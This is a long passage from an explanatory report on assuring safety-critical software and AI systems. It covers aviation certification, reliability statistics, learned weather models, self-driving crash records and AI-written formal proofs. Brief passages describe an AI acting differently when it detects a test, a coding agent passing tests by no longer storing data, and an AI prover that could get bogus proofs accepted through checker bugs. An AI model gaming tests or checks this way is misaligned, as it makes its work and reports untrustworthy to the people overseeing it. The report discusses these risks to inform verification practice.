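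EASA began by writing general rules. Its guidance asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the training process and that the model performs well on data it has not seen. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only models trained in advance on labelled examples, and none at level A or B. EASA proposed its first regulations on AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet responded by September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA also published draft guidance on systems that may operate with no person present.

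SAE and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, are preparing a joint standard for machine learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave the standard's publication date as June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, due at the end of December. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three aerospace companies, write that the first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for the higher levels. For now, this keeps learned models out of the aircraft functions where a failure would be most dangerous.

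### Does good paperwork mean good software?

The FAA has objected that the draft standard puts too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on the finished model. It wants measurements of the model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly.

Critics have long made a similar complaint about DO-178C and its predecessor, DO-178B. Most of the objectives concern plans, reviews and records, so a company can meet them all and still have errors in its code. In 2007 a committee of the US National Research Council argued that developers should provide direct evidence that a system has the properties its users depend on, because following a good process does not prove that it does. Some evidence supported the critics. British researchers analysed software for the C-130J military transport aircraft that had gone through the DO-178B process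 and found further errors, with apparently no fewer in level A code than in level B code. RATP also found unsafe bugs when it used proofs to check railway software that had passed validation.

Defenders of the rules can point to aviation's safety record. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wrote in 2011 that the existing approach had worked very well, although nobody could say exactly why. The rules may help in ways that are hard to measure, by forcing engineers to write requirements down and giving independent reviewers time to question them. Experienced staff and cautious managers may also produce good software whatever the rules are. The safety record can't show how much each factor contributes, because almost every airliner maker follows much the same process.

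A different weakness is that the level of scrutiny under DO-178C depends on how severe engineers judge a failure would be, and they make that judgement before anyone tests or proves the code. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a flight-control function named MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. The software did what its requirements specified, but Boeing had not classed a false activation as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly.

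The safety record also comes almost entirely from software that people wrote to explicit requirements, so it is weak evidence about learned models, for which tracing and coverage no longer work. Experience with low-risk functions will help regulators judge the new methods, but it cannot by itself show that a model is safe enough for level A, where the acceptable failure rate is too low to confirm by testing.

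## Can testing stand in for analysis?

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of a critical system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The most direct evidence that an opaque design meets this target is a record of trials, and the necessary length of that record can be found with a short calculation.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it runs, and the runs are independent of each other. The chance that it completes n runs without failing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

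(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 runs without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the system fails at most about three times in a thousand runs. To show with the same confidence that it fails at most once in a billion hours, the engineer needs 3 ÷ 10<sup>−9</sup>, or three billion, hours without a failure. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 342,000 years to log that many hours, and a thousand aircraft would need about 342 years.

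In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

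The target of one failure per billion hours is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also note that the official figure leaves out software faults, which authorities handle through standards such as DO-178C.

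Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record says about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing.

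### Attempts to shorten the test

Testing reveals faults more and more slowly as programmers correct them, because the faults that remain cause failures less often. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project how a program would improve with each correction. Its chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first correction to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in a military control system, where making failures about 3.6 times rarer took almost twelve times as much testing.

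Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could confirm the first figure and calculate the second. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers also can't check independence at very low failure rates. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred-year test would probably not detect it.

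Engineers know more about a system than its test record, and this knowledge can count as evidence. A contributor to a system safety mailing list argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that nobody develops a self-driving car without taking many precautions, so test miles should add to the confidence that those precautions justify. The same contributor conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove. This is because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, an engineer who believes after a 1,000-hour test that a system will probably run for a million hours must have more or less believed it from the start.

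A developer's past successes don't support that much confidence. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, a method that has worked ten times out of ten has an 11 in 12 chance of working again. They thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no case where proofs had done so. CompCert is arguably such a case now, apart from the unproved items in its trusted base.

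### Miles without a death

Car safety in the United States is the responsibility of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), about 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2025. To show that a self-driving car is no more deadly, its developer would need

3 ÷ (1.10 / 100,000,000) ≈ 273 million miles

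without a death. The distance grows as human drivers get safer. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA (2026) projected a rate of 0.99, which would raise it to about 303 million miles.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) did this calculation with the 2013 rate, which was almost the same as the 2025 rate, and then repeated it for less serious events and stronger claims.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
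|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 percent below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The numbers in the second row are so much larger because a precise estimate requires observing many failures. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to support the easiest claim about deaths and about 500 years for the hardest, but only a month or two for the easiest claims about crashes and injuries.

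### What the calculation assumes

A clean test record supports a claim about the future only if future conditions resemble the tests. Driving 300 million miles in Arizona provides little evidence of how a car will handle snow. Littlewood and Strigini likewise note that a program's reliability can differ greatly between customers because they use it differently. A clean record is also unreliable evidence about an AI system that behaves differently when it detects a test.

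The system must also stay the same. Software companies release new versions constantly, and any change can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini write that the only way to be confident in a correction seems to be running the corrected program for a long time without a failure. Taken strictly, this means restarting the count after every update. But most updates change only part of the system, so some of the old evidence still counts. An engineer has to understand the design to say how much. This is easier when the design has separate parts than when one network does everything, because retraining can change the network's behaviour on any input.

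### Weather forecasts, scored every day

Weather forecasters can check every prediction against the actual weather within days, which has let them adopt opaque models quickly and with good evidence.

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how the air in each box will change over the next few minutes. The program repeats this calculation until it reaches the forecast date. Individual clouds are smaller than the boxes, so scientists represent them with approximations tuned by experiment. Nobody can tell what such a program will predict without running it, but a meteorologist can examine each equation.

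A learned forecast replaces the equations with a neural network. Given the state of the atmosphere, the network predicts its state some hours later, and the program feeds each prediction back in to get the next. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both types. It trained one of its learned models, which produces many alternative forecasts at once, first on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022 and then on more recent data.

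ECMWF put its first learned forecasting system into regular service in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one, and reported that the learned system used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast (ECMWF, 2025). *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) found that the learned forecasts' errors several days ahead were typically 5 to 15 percent smaller. The learned forecasts also located tropical cyclones better but generally underestimated their strength.

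Google DeepMind's learned model did better still in the 2026 hurricane season. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares its forecasts with the US National Hurricane Center's official ones for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths up to 30 percent more accurately at five days, and their strength about as accurately. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the Florida Panhandle from the beginning.

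Learned models have been less impressive at predicting how strong a storm will become. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested DeepMind's model on 41 storms from 2025. For about 90 percent of them, the model gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based system did, but its predictions of peak winds did not show a similar improvement over that system's. Lowry writes that ECMWF's learned model was so poor at predicting storm strength in 2025 that a forecaster would have done better with historical averages. Because every storm provides a measurement, ECMWF's developers could see the error and work on it. In August 2026 they introduced a correction that cut the error by a factor of three when they applied it to the 2025 storms.

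Daily forecast scores can miss physical faults in a model. Warm air rises near the equator and sinks further north and south, and in the first version of ECMWF's learned weather model this circulation was too strong at high altitudes. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new version corrects the fault, but that the correction did not directly improve the scores. Scientists noticed the fault because they knew from physics how the air should move. A model with such a fault might do badly in weather unlike anything in its training data, even if it scores well on ordinary days.

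### What learned forecasts take from physics

Learned forecasts still depend on physics-based systems. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave large gaps, so ECMWF combines their measurements with a short physics-based forecast to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere. Both the learned and the physics-based forecasts start from this estimate, known as an analysis. The historical data used to train the learned model came from the same kind of process.

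That dependence caused trouble when ECMWF prepared a new version of its physics-based system. Clare and colleagues found that starting the old learned model from the new system's analysis, its estimate of the current weather, increased errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20 percent. The developers fixed this by training the model further on examples of the new analysis, though a small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic. They also built limits into the network so that, for instance, it cannot predict a negative amount of rain. These limits give the opaque design a small property that can be analyzed.

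Google DeepMind has begun to reduce this dependence. Its *WeatherNext 3* also takes in recent satellite images and learns from measurements at weather stations, partly because a model that learns only from analyses inherits their errors.

### Driving by rules or by example

Most early self-driving cars had separate modules for recognising objects, predicting how those objects would move, and planning a path. The recogniser was usually a neural network, but engineers could write explicit rules for the planner.

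Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driving systems to carmakers, published such rules in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One gives the minimum distance a car must keep from the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The formula describes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at rate c, while the rear car accelerates at rate a during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at no less than rate b. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

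If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 metres per second squared, the rear car needs a gap of about 40 metres. If engineers assume that the rear car will brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the gap shrinks to 22 metres. A short gap is convenient in traffic, so the choice of b is a compromise between safety and usefulness, but anyone can see the chosen value and argue about it.

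Mobileye's engineers proved that cars will not collide if they all follow the rules. The proof assumes that each car knows the positions and speeds of the others, and that knowledge depends on the learned recogniser. To test the recogniser with fewer miles of driving, Mobileye proposed building one that uses cameras and another that uses radar and laser sensors, then calculating how rarely both would fail together. The calculation relies on nearly the same independence assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment undermined. Cameras and radar differ more than two programs written from one specification do, but some scenes may be difficult for both.

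At the other extreme, a single network can turn camera images directly into steering commands. Engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia demonstrated this in 2016 with a network trained on about 72 hours of human driving. They did not explicitly train it to detect the edges of the road, but it learned to use them because they helped predict how the driver would steer.

Until 2023, Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving, used neural networks to interpret camera images and a large amount of hand-written code to plan the car's actions. In version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of that code on city streets with a network trained on millions of video clips. Programmers no longer had to anticipate each situation, but they lost an easy way to correct mistakes. When NHTSA objected in 2022 that Teslas were rolling slowly through stop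 signs, Tesla could disable the feature responsible. With the new design, engineers mostly have to change the training and test the result again.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using the system had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. The older design made mistakes too, and a human driver is supposed to supervise both, so these reports don't show which is safer.

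### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so its record is easier to interpret. In a 2025 study, Waymo researchers compared the cars' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to the end of that January, with those expected of human drivers in the same cities. They took Waymo's crashes from its mandatory reports to NHTSA and estimated the human crash rate from police records. They excluded motorways and adjusted for unreported injuries and for Waymo driving more in some neighbourhoods than others. Waymo's cars were in 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96 percent fewer injury crashes at junctions, and 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than estimated for human drivers.

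Critics object that Waymo's own staff wrote the study and that the adjustments are uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite one estimate that a quarter of injuries go unreported. The human figures also include old cars and drunk drivers, so a sober person in a new car is a tougher comparison. The insurer Swiss Re partly answered these objections in a 2024 study with Waymo that used insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to about 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers. Errors in the adjustments can't easily explain such large differences, so Waymo's cars very probably injured fewer people on those streets than human drivers would have.

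The study can't establish much about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the 95 percent upper limit on their death rate would be 3 ÷ 56.7 million, or about 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the national rate. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was then adding about two million a week, far more than Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet. A company can therefore drive hundreds of millions of miles in a few years, but only by carrying passengers before it has the evidence about deaths.

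The cars and their driving conditions have changed over time. Waymo began taking passengers on motorways in November 2025, and its record on city streets is of limited use there. That autumn, the Austin school district counted about twenty times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, several of them after Waymo had changed the software to prevent it. Waymo then issued a recall to update the software again. None of the incidents injured anyone, so a comparison of injury rates would not have shown the problem.

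### What regulators asked for

American law does not require NHTSA to approve self-driving software before a company uses it. Since 2021 the agency has required companies to report crashes, and in June 2025 it relaxed those rules, including some deadlines and the requirements for reporting minor damage. It can also investigate and order recalls, so federal supervision depends mostly on how the software performs on the road. California also requires permits for testing and for carrying passengers.

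Other governments ask for more evidence in advance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk drivers. In January 2026 a United Nations working party approved a draft regulation that would require manufacturers to present a structured argument that the car is safe, pass an audit of how they manage safety, and keep reporting after the car goes on sale. In April 2025 China's authorities told carmakers to get approval before sending updates to driver-assistance software, which addresses the problem that evidence from an older version may not apply to the new one.

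### When trials are enough

Testing can replace analysis when failures happen often enough to measure, when people can tolerate those failures, and when the system and its surroundings stay much the same. Weather forecasting comes close to meeting these conditions. Forecasters score thousands of predictions a day, and can run a new model beside the old one or try it on past storms before relying on it. A bad hurricane forecast can lead to deaths, but human forecasters compare several models before they issue a warning. But they have the least evidence about rare events, such as a storm that suddenly strengthens.

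Self-driving car companies can measure how often their cars cause minor crashes and most injuries, but deaths are too rare to measure until many people have used the cars. Companies can limit the harm from early failures by expanding slowly, starting at low speeds on familiar streets. This approach doesn't work for flight controls, where even one failure is unacceptable.

A large amount of test data is not enough if using the system changes the conditions the data was collected under. The Pittsburgh pneumonia models tested well, but only on patients who had received the usual care. Doctors following the models' advice would have withdrawn that care from some of these patients.

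## What does a proof cost, and what changes when AI writes it?

A proof can cover rare cases that no affordable amount of testing would reach, but for decades proofs were too expensive for almost all programs. The usual yardstick is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose code researchers in Sydney proved correct in 2009. It is a microkernel, which does only the jobs an operating system can't leave to ordinary programs, such as passing messages between them and controlling which memory each one may use.

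### What seL4 cost

seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof ran to about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts the work at 20 person-years, or half a working day for each line of C. The kernel's developers, a research group named Trustworthy Systems, count about 25 person-years for everything from design to proof. That includes a lot of new research and tools, and they think they could do it again in less than ten.

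Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers, put its cost at less than $400 per line of code, excluding one-off spending on tools, in microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). Pistachio, an unproved kernel built a few years earlier in similar circumstances, cost between a third and a half as much. But Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certifying software at one of the upper levels of the Common Criteria, the international successor to the Orange Book. At that rate seL4 would have cost $8.7 million instead of less than $3.5 million. If these estimates, which are the developers' own, are roughly right, the proof saved money for customers who would otherwise have paid for certification, but not for those content with ordinary software.

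Proving seL4 correct slowed it very little. Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages, so developers judge these kernels largely by how fast they deliver one. In 2009 seL4 delivered a message in 224 processor cycles. OKL4, a related commercial kernel, took 206 with handwritten assembly and 756 with ordinary C. seL4's developers had written a fast route for common messages. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe how they later proved that route correct too, along with the kernel's machine code.

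Anyone who changes the kernel also has to repair the proof. In a discussion hosted by seL4, one developer said this took significant work but that the team could sustain it. Changing a central part of the kernel can invalidate much of the proof, but this had seldom happened, partly because the team picks changes that suit the existing design. New features often go into an experimental version first, and some stay there for a long time because they need more work before anyone can prove them correct.

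The upkeep is useful because a proof stops working when someone breaks a rule the code depends on. In *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026), the cryptographic engineer Adam Langley points out that programmers usually record these rules in a comment at best, and that a growing team soon loses track of them.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Language models then began to write proofs. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert reported that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, could complete many complex steps but still needed a "project manager". Paraskevopoulou (2026) later used it to prove one step of CertiRocq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. Claude produced about 6,000 lines of proof in 94.5 hours. People guided it but wrote none of the proof code. Experts had spent several months on a 4,200-line proof of a closely related step, but Claude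 used that proof as a template, so the comparison favors Claude.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, went much further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Few such libraries have a formal specification, so the team used existing tests.

A fuzz test is a short program that passes data to some part of a library. A tool runs it on millions of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for a large number of open-source libraries. Whoever writes a fuzz test has already said, in effect, that the program should survive any input. The team compiled each test, with the library code it uses, into a single program P for RISC-V, a type of processor with an openly published instruction set. The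 theorem to prove in Rocq was then roughly

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, P exits normally when run on x.

A normal exit means no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The theorem is about compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel, the small core that checks each step, accepted or rejected them. Suppose a library reads a length from a file and copies that many bytes into a 256-byte buffer. To prove the copy safe, Claude has to show that the length can't exceed 256 at that point. If the library never checks the length, Claude can't complete the proof, and the step that fails shows what kind of input would cause an overflow. A fuzzer finds the same bug only if it happens to generate such an input.

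EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 fuzz tests safe in a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total. About 600,000 of those lines are for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. seL4's proof was shorter relative to its code and established much more. It had 23 lines per line of C, and a line of C usually compiles to several instructions.

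Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. According to the change log of another library, zlib (*A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*), Theorem found a bug that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte space. The bug had been there since version 1.2.8, released in 2013. It is unclear from the log whether Theorem found it during the October project.

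Each condition in the theorems leaves something out.

| Condition | What the proof does not cover |
|---|---|
| Input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| One fuzz test at a time | Parts of the library that the test doesn't reach |
| A single thread | Errors that occur when several threads interfere with each other |
| A static program, with all its libraries built in | Problems in loading shared libraries |
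| A fixed amount of memory | Behaviour with a different amount |
| A model of RISC-V and Linux | Other processors, faulty hardware, and any mistake in the model |
| Normal exit | Wrong answers |

Some proofs cover only a patched version of the library, so users don't benefit until its maintainers accept the patch. Claude failed to prove some other targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets.

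The last condition in the table is probably the most important, because a login program that accepts every password also exits normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such errors rarely trigger anything an automated tool can detect. In one case, Claude did prove a stronger property, that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the format's published description.

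The restriction to RISC-V is already less serious. Most servers use x86 processors and most phones use Arm, and a proof about RISC-V code establishes little about the different instructions a compiler produces for those processors. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about an entire x86 program running on Linux.

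In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents proved that the Arm machine code of Signal's main library keeps messages secret, even if an attacker later steals some of the keys. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The code was unmodified, so this is evidence that AI can prove more about software people already use than that it won't crash.

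### lean-zip: a proof that made optimisation safer

lean-zip, a project led by Kim Morrison, is a compression program written in Lean. Its central theorem is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original:

decompress(compress(x)) = x.

AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and Lean checked the proof after every change. If the proof failed, the agents had to repair the program or the proof before they could keep the change. A separate benchmark measured speed. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports one comparison in which lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of files in 4.57 seconds and a Rust program took 5.77 seconds. Other libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory. But the agents could try risky changes without anyone reviewing each one, much as Amazon's engineers could safely rearrange their proved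 assembly code.

Kiran Gopinathan then searched lean-zip for bugs using a fuzzer and Claude. In 105 million runs, there were no memory errors in the code generated from Lean, according to extracts on jmason.ie (2026). Gopinathan did find two bugs elsewhere, described in *who watches the watchers* on kirancodes.me. One was in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. It took a size from the file and reserved that much memory without checking it, so a malicious file could crash the program. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

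### What remains expensive

A program that returns every file unchanged compresses nothing, yet it also satisfies lean-zip's central theorem, and Lean would accept a one-line proof that it does. To rule out such a program, someone has to notice the gap in the theorem and either specify the compressed format or measure the size of the output. Lorica describes a similar real case, where a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed every test.

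Mistakes can be harder to see when AI also writes the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of programs that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers supplied the false step that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51 (the right answer is 45). One program translated it with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the translated statement is vacuously true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5 percent of the time but were faithful only 60.5 percent of the time.

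A proof about software also depends on whether the formal model matches the code. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude translate one of Anthropic's own software packages into Lean, and a few prompts led to 16 proposed fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way of finding bugs, but point out that Claude could have left an error path out of the translation without affecting the proofs. When researchers asked Claude for a model of a particular database component, it instead produced something close to the appendix of a well-known paper. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells help with such problems, but their examples come from other people's research.

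One remedy is to test the model against the program. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean, line by line, and compare each copy with the original on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. Python has no precise written definition, so they took the interpreter's behaviour as the standard. The agents had covered 16 percent of it by November 2026 and turned up 418 bug reports. This method works for recording what a program does, but not for deciding what it ought to do.

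People therefore still have to read specifications. The Signal proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model being correct. That is a lot to review, though far less than 6.5 million lines. GitHub and Microsoft are experimenting with tools for this work. In *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026), a team agrees on what the software should do before an AI agent writes it, and proofs replace most of the line-by-line review.

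Writing a specification can be worth the effort even before there is any code to verify. Engineers on the Monad blockchain began formalising a rule about account balances when they had only a written proposal, and within a few weeks they found a flaw in the design (category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*).

### A bug in Lean's proof checker

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that was invalid but that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which did not fully check certain complicated data type definitions.

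Three days later Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone who used the same trick could make Lean accept any theorem. According to an August account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

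The trick also got past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest. It did not get past nanoda, a separately written checker, on its own, but Kumar could get past nanoda by combining it with an unrelated bug (Lean, 2026). The developers fixed several other kernel bugs around this time. According to later notes from Lean, one of these bugs let through a bogus proof that nanoda also accepted.

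Two checkers are therefore safer than one, but not as safe as they would be if their bugs were independent, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 versions of a program. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says two of the alternative checkers have been proved correct (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). Someone writing an honest proof would be unlikely to stumble on a bug like Kumar's. But training rewards an AI prover for getting proofs accepted, and the prover could do that by exploiting a bug in the checker.

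In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposes tests for anyone relying on AI-written Lean. The first is to compare the formal statement with the claim in ordinary language. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Buzzard also shows a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A specification that demands too little is more dangerous because it can still be proved.

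The next test is to compile the code, which can be a large job. Anthropic's models generated about 6 billion tokens, or fragments of text, while writing a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory checking it, so Anthropic had to lend him a 96-core machine. A reader should also check that the proof adds no axioms, since a proof that assumes its conclusion will still compile. The same checks apply to software. Running the proofs would have exposed the errors in libcrux that Cryspen's default settings hid.

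### Will proved software become normal?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argued that for most programs, bugs had cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and that AI would reverse this by making proofs cheap. He also expected demand for proofs to grow, because people can't review all the code AI writes and a proof would let them skip the review. Some developers already work this way. Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library, said "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," according to slides published by Lean (2026).

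A proof is worth buying when it adds less to the price of the code than it saves by preventing bugs. AI can therefore make a proof worth buying even though it also makes unproved code cheaper and the proved version will still cost more. Suppose proved code costs $400 per line and unproved code $160, which is roughly the ratio for seL4, and the proof would prevent bugs costing $100 per line. The proof adds $240 to save $100. If AI makes both kinds of code ten times cheaper, the proof adds only $24 and still saves $100.

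This calculation assumes that bugs in unproved code will do as much harm as before. AI can reduce that harm in other ways, such as finding bugs directly. *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, 2026) describes having Claude find and remove or block code that a particular installation doesn't need, so that attackers can't reach any unknown bugs there. If such methods cut the remaining losses to $10 per line, the proof would again cost more than it saved. But attackers also have AI, and Anthropic's researchers write that it now finds and exploits bugs easily, which raises the losses again.

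Kleppmann also notes that users, not developers, bear much of the cost of bugs, so a developer may refuse to pay for a proof that would benefit everyone. Proofs have also become cheaper much faster than specifications have. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk investment, and recommends also looking for other methods for larger ones. That seems the most likely path, because a program like a compression library changes slowly and millions of people share the benefit of one specification. A company's billing program, by contrast, has few users and changes with every new tariff, and AI can now rewrite it faster than the company can decide exactly what it should do.

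## Which conditions let analyzable designs survive competition?

Cheaper proofs reduce only one of the costs a builder considers when choosing a design. Suppose a builder can choose between an analyzable design and an opaque one that performs better. The analyzable design makes financial sense if

sL + M > G + A.

L is the expected loss from the failures that the analyzable design would prevent, and s is the share of that loss that falls on the builder. M is the profit from any market that a regulator would otherwise close to the builder. On the other side, G is the performance gap, measured in lost profit, and A is the assurance cost. (For an aligned AI system, researchers call the equivalent of G and A the alignment tax.)

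In an invented example, a company makes controllers for electric heaters. Its opaque software has a 2 percent chance of containing a fault that would cause $200 million of fire damage, so the expected loss is $4 million. A proved version would cut the chance to 0.2 percent and the expected loss to $0.4 million, which makes L $3.6 million. The proved version heats rooms more slowly, which would cost the company $1 million in profit, and the proof would cost $1.5 million. If the company has to pay for all the damage, it chooses the proof, because giving up $2.5 million saves it $3.6 million. If homeowners and their insurers pay three quarters of the damage, the proof would save the company only $0.9 million, so it keeps the opaque software, even though everyone together would be better off with the proof.

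Now suppose a country admits only heaters with proved controllers, and sales there would bring in $2 million of profit. The left side rises to $2.9 million, so the company pays for the proof. Without those sales, even a free proof would not have been enough, because the $1 million performance gap would exceed the $0.9 million in savings.

Homeowners could also offer to pay more for the safer heater, but only if they can tell which one it is.

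### Buyers who cannot see quality

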